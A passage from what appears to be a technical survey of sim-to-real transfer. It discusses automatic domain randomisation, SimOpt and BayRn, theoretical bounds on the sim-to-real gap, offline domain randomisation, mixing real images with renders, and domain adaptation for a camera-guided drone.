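The benefit for the robot's movements was larger. Two policies learned to turn a block in the hand, with equal computing power and about 14 days of training each. In simulation, the one trained on hand-tuned ranges averaged 42.5 successful turns out of 50 and the ADR one 40.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the hand-tuned policy averaged 2.7 turns and the ADR policy 13.3. However, the hand-tuned ranges were outdated, because they came from an earlier project and nobody had adjusted them to later changes in the hardware. The policy from that project had dropped from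 18.8 turns to 4.0 when the researchers reran it on the changed setup.

After months of further training, another ADR policy completed a full scramble of the Rubik's cube, which is as hard as solving it, in two of ten attempts. It used sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of the faces, and it completed no full scrambles with cameras alone.

Part of ADR's advantage comes from widening the ranges during training. In simulation, policies trained on wide ranges from the start learned much more slowly than one whose ranges grew, and they learned more slowly the wider their ranges were.

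ADR never checks its ranges against the real world. It widens each range for as long as the learner can still perform the task, so a range may end up too narrow to include the real value or far wider than the task needs. A developer still has to choose which settings to vary, because ADR can't add any itself.

### Fitting the ranges to reality

SimOpt, the method of Chebotar and colleagues, uses recordings from the real robot. It describes the settings $\xi$ by a normal distribution $p_\phi$, whose average and spread are $\phi$, and repeats these steps:

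1. Train a policy in simulation with settings drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run it a few times on the real robot and record what the sensors report.
3. Run the same policy in many simulations with different settings.
4. Shift the distribution towards the settings whose recordings most resemble the real ones.

In symbols, round $i$ solves

$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\big[D(\tau_\xi, \tau_{\text{real}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}\big(p_{\phi_{i+1}} \,\|\, p_{\phi_i}\big) \le \epsilon,$$

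where $\tau_\xi$ and $\tau_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real recordings, $D$ measures how much they differ, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the distribution has moved. The limit $\epsilon$ is there because the policy has only trained on the old distribution and may behave erratically far from it.

The method needs only sensor readings from the real robot, not a score for how well it did. For the peg task, these were the arm's joint angles and the peg's position. Nobody had to measure the rope's thickness or stiffness. Chebotar and colleagues tested the method on two different robots and report that it needed very few real trials to transfer policies for the peg task and for opening a drawer. In a simulated version of the drawer task, starting with cautious ranges and updating them worked better than starting with very wide ones.

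SimOpt's objective averages the mismatch over the distribution, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the single best-matching simulation. The limit on each step slows this narrowing, but enough rounds could remove most of the randomisation.

BayRn, by Fabio Muratore and colleagues, directly optimises real-world performance, which is what the developer cares about. He and Xu describe it as tuning the distribution by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next ranges to try. The drawback is that each new set of ranges requires training a policy and scoring it on the robot.

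Both ideas have counterparts for image networks. The cowpea project searched for camera settings that matched the statistics of photographs, an idea similar to SimOpt's. NVIDIA's engineers changed their door scenes by hand after checking errors on real images, which is roughly the process BayRn automates.

### A bound on the loss

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved how badly a policy trained on randomised simulations can do. By "sim-to-real gap" they mean how much less reward it earns on the real system than the best possible policy would. A task has $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so the gap can't exceed $H$. They assume that:

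- the real system is one of the $M$ simulated ones;
- the robot can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average;
- training finds the policy with the highest average reward over the $M$ systems, all equally likely;
- the policy can use everything it has observed so far in the task.

The central argument is short. Suppose that some benchmark policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most $C$ in every simulated system. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average shortfall is at most $C$ as well. No shortfall can be negative, so the $M$ shortfalls add up to at most $MC$, and the one on the real system can't be larger than that. By constructing a suitable benchmark policy, Chen and colleagues obtain

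$$\text{Gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right).$$

The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. If every pair of simulated systems also differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only with a power of $\log H$, but it also grows in proportion to $M^3$.

These upper limits are loose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives less than the trivial limit $H$ only if $H$ is greater than $D^2M^3$. With 10 candidate systems and $D = 10$, $H$ must exceed 100,000 steps. Chen and colleagues also proved that for some sets of systems, every policy has a gap of at least order $\sqrt{DMH}$. Going from 10 to 100 candidates multiplies this lower limit by about 3 and the upper one by at least 32, so the actual gap could grow by any factor between those two.

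When settings vary continuously, the number of candidates is infinite, and the argument uses a probability instead. Let $\nu_\epsilon$ be the chance of drawing a simulation within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real system. If the policy's reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance near the real system, then

$$\text{Gap} \le \frac{C}{\nu_\epsilon} + L\epsilon.$$

This formula relates the guarantee to the choice of ranges. If the ranges miss the real system by more than $\epsilon$, $\nu_\epsilon$ is zero and there is no guarantee. If they include it, doubling the range of each of ten settings reduces $\nu_\epsilon$ by a factor of about 1,000.

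### Why memory helps

Suppose a robot has to push a box, and one kind of push works only on a slippery floor while another works only on a rough one. If its policy has no memory and can't tell the floors apart, at least half its pushes fail on one of them, so its loss grows in proportion to $H$. With memory, it can try one push, then repeat it if it worked or switch if it didn't, so it fails at most once.

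The OpenAI policy had memory, and in simulation it went through a clear adjustment period over the first few turns of the cube. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy was learning how that particular simulated hand and cube behaved.

A detector that receives one photograph at a time has no such opportunity, so this part of the theory doesn't apply to most networks trained on renders. It would apply to a network that receives many images from the same camera. In the paint example, the average brightness of 100 parts under one lamp gives the lamp's effect to within about 0.1. A network that subtracted this average could judge the paint almost perfectly, however wide the simulated range was.

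### When recorded data improve on uniform ranges

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, note that the uniform bound grows roughly as the cube of the number of candidate simulators, partly because uniform ranges ignore any data that already exist from the real system. Offline domain randomisation uses such data without new trials. If the recordings consist of states $s_i$, actions $a_i$ and the states $s_i'$ that followed, it chooses the distribution that makes them most probable:

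$$\max_{\phi} \sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)\big],$$

where $P_\xi$ is the probability that the simulator with settings $\xi$ gives to each outcome.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution approaches the true settings as the amount of data grows. They assume, among other things, that the simulator can reproduce the real system, that outcome probabilities change smoothly with the settings, and that the recordings distinguish the true settings from all others. The last assumption can easily fail. If the recorded robot never slipped, for example, many values of friction may fit the data equally well. The method then narrows the settings down only to a group that would all have produced the same recordings.

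By the averaging argument, fitting the distribution could lower the bound on the gap. With 100 equally likely candidate simulators, the gap is at most $100C$. If the fitted distribution gives the true simulator a probability of one half, the gap is at most $2C$. But the proof concerns ever-larger datasets, so a developer can't use it to determine how many recordings are enough.

### Effects that no setting can produce

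The main theorems in both papers assume that some combination of settings reproduces the real system. Muratore and colleagues caution that a simulator remains an approximation even when its settings are identified very accurately. If the simulator has no battery model, no value of friction or mass will make the motors weaken as the charge runs down. A fitting method may raise the friction to match the weak motors, and the simulated robot will then be wrong whenever the battery is full. Image simulators have the same limitation, since no strength of random depth noise will produce the holes in a real depth image.

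Fickinger and colleagues consider this case separately. The fit then tends towards the simulator that best explains the data, and the loss bound gains an extra term proportional to $H^2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the real and fitted systems in the probability of what happens next. More data can't remove this term, because the error comes from the simulator itself. For a task of 100 steps, $H^2$ is 10,000, so $\Delta$ has to be well below 1% for the bound to be useful.

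Fitting can do harm. Under the paper's assumptions, it eventually removes all randomisation, which is ideal if the fitted simulator is correct. If the simulator is slightly wrong, the policy will have trained only on one inaccurate simulation, as it would have without randomisation. It is therefore sensible to keep some spread around the fitted values, though neither theory gives the amount.

### Adding real images

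Real images contain the missing effects whether or not anyone has modelled them. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that adding even a small number to a set of renders can improve a detector substantially. But comparing the mixed set with the real images alone can give the opposite impression. In the fruit experiment, adding 50 photographs to 1,000 renders raised the score on plastic fruit by 0.35, but training on the photographs alone worked just as well. On the car doors, adding renders to the photographs helped only when the test conditions differed from those in the photographs. Renders also helped with the scratched jet engine blades, where there were only 20 photographs.

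A simple model makes sense of part of this pattern. Suppose that renders alone give an estimate with a fixed squared error of 0.25, because the simulator is wrong, and that $n$ photographs give an unbiased one with an error of $1/n$. The best weighted average of the two has an error of

$$\frac{0.25 \times 1/n}{0.25 + 1/n}.$$

Adding renders to 4 photographs halves the error from 0.25 to 0.125, but adding them to 100 lowers it only from 0.0100 to 0.0096. Renders should therefore matter most when real images are scarce. This doesn't hold when the test images differ from the photographs, because the photographs then give a biased estimate too.

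The largest reported reduction in real training data comes from robot grasping. He and Xu describe RCAN, which redraws both randomised and real images in one standard simulated style. It grasped 70% of objects with no real-world training and 91% after 5,000 real grasps. The 91% result was comparable to that of QT-Opt, which had trained on 580,000 real grasps.

Developers commonly either fine-tune on the photographs after training on the renders or mix the two throughout training. Simple mixing can give the photographs too little weight, because with 50 of them among 1,000 renders, a batch of 32 images contains only one or two. Drawing the photographs more often fixes this, but the network may then memorise them.

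### Competing explanations for the gain

Hofmeijer and colleagues call it an open question why so few real images can help so much. The real images may correct inaccuracies in the simulated sensor or scene, or stop the network from relying on shortcuts that worked only in the renders. They may also compensate for the wrong mix of object appearances in the renders. Or they may mainly change how the last layers combine features that were already adequate, an idea that draws on Ljungqvist and colleagues' comparison of layers.

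The last of these concerns where the network changes, so it could be true alongside any of the others. Armouti and colleagues' radar experiment is evidence that it is not the full explanation, because fitting a new final layer on real data removed only part of the extra error.

Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest using synthetic data for controlled experiments on such questions. One could build a second simulator that stands in for reality and differs from the first in a single known way:

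| Explanation | How the second simulator differs | Extra images that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor errors | It adds noise and blur | Images with the new noise and blur, even of familiar objects |
| Shortcuts | A texture that identified one class now appears on all of them | Images that break the link, even with the old sensor |
| Wrong mix | It shows more small and distant objects | Images with the new mix, even with the old sensor and textures |

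After training on the first simulator, the network would be trained further on 10, 50 or 200 images from the second. Repeating this with only the last layers trainable would show how much of each problem can be corrected in those layers. A test on real images could then compare the same partial remedies with training on ordinary labelled photographs. If the sensor were the main problem, for instance, renders with that camera's measured noise and blur should produce most of the gain.

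The car-door experiment includes one such comparison. Real photographs of undamaged doors improved the network trained on renders, so part of the benefit of real data didn't require real examples of the defect. But these photographs introduced the real camera, surfaces and background all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Domain adaptation and randomisation

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields*, combined domain adaptation with randomisation for a drone that avoids obstacles using one ordinary camera. They reconstructed ten scenes from video and trained the drone's policy in nine of them. The drone carried a cheaper camera than the one used to film the scenes, so colours, exposure and lens distortion differed.

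They adapted the policy with several minutes of video from the drone's camera. A second network, the discriminator, learned to classify images as simulated or real using the policy's internal image features. The part of the policy that computes these features learned to make simulated and real images indistinguishable to the discriminator, while the policy continued learning to fly.

The complete system succeeded in 9 of 10 simulated flights and 8 of 10 real ones. Most of the real failures happened when air from the propellers blew leaves into the drone's path, an effect the simulation did not include. Training used real video, so the transfer isn't zero-shot under the stricter definition, although Huang and colleagues call it that.

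The two methods can't be compared numerically on the real flights, because Huang and colleagues don't give success rates for either one alone. They report that randomisation alone failed to transfer visually, and that adaptation alone could navigate but often hit foliage. The complete system also had an additional stage of training. The visual randomisation was mild, with colours varying by a factor of only 0.8 to 1.3, plus small shifts and noise. It may have failed because of those narrow ranges rather than because of a general weakness in randomisation.

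A simple classifier measured the effect on the features by predicting from them which of five differently coloured versions of the simulation an image came from. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 91% of the time for the basic policy, 71% with randomisation, 54% with adaptation and 40% with both. Adaptation evidently removed more information about style than randomisation did, even though it had never trained on those five versions. This doesn't establish that the features kept everything needed for flying.

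A bound that He and Xu quote for two-class problems explains the risk. For a classifier $h$,

$$E_{\text{real}}(h) \le E_{\text{sim}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda^*,$$

where $d$ measures how different the simulated and real inputs are, and $\lambda^*$ is the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve on both domains. Adaptation reduces $d$. But if it does so by discarding features that distinguish the classes, $\lambda^*$ rises, and unlabelled images can't reveal this.

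Aligning whole images brought only limited gains for object detectors in work cited by Hofmeijer and colleagues, because most of each image is background. Alignment can also go wrong when the real scenes contain different things from the synthetic ones, as in Prakash and colleagues' experiment with simple shapes. Randomisation avoids this problem because it doesn't try to match a particular set of photographs, which also makes it more practical for a developer whose product will go to hundreds of factories with different cameras.
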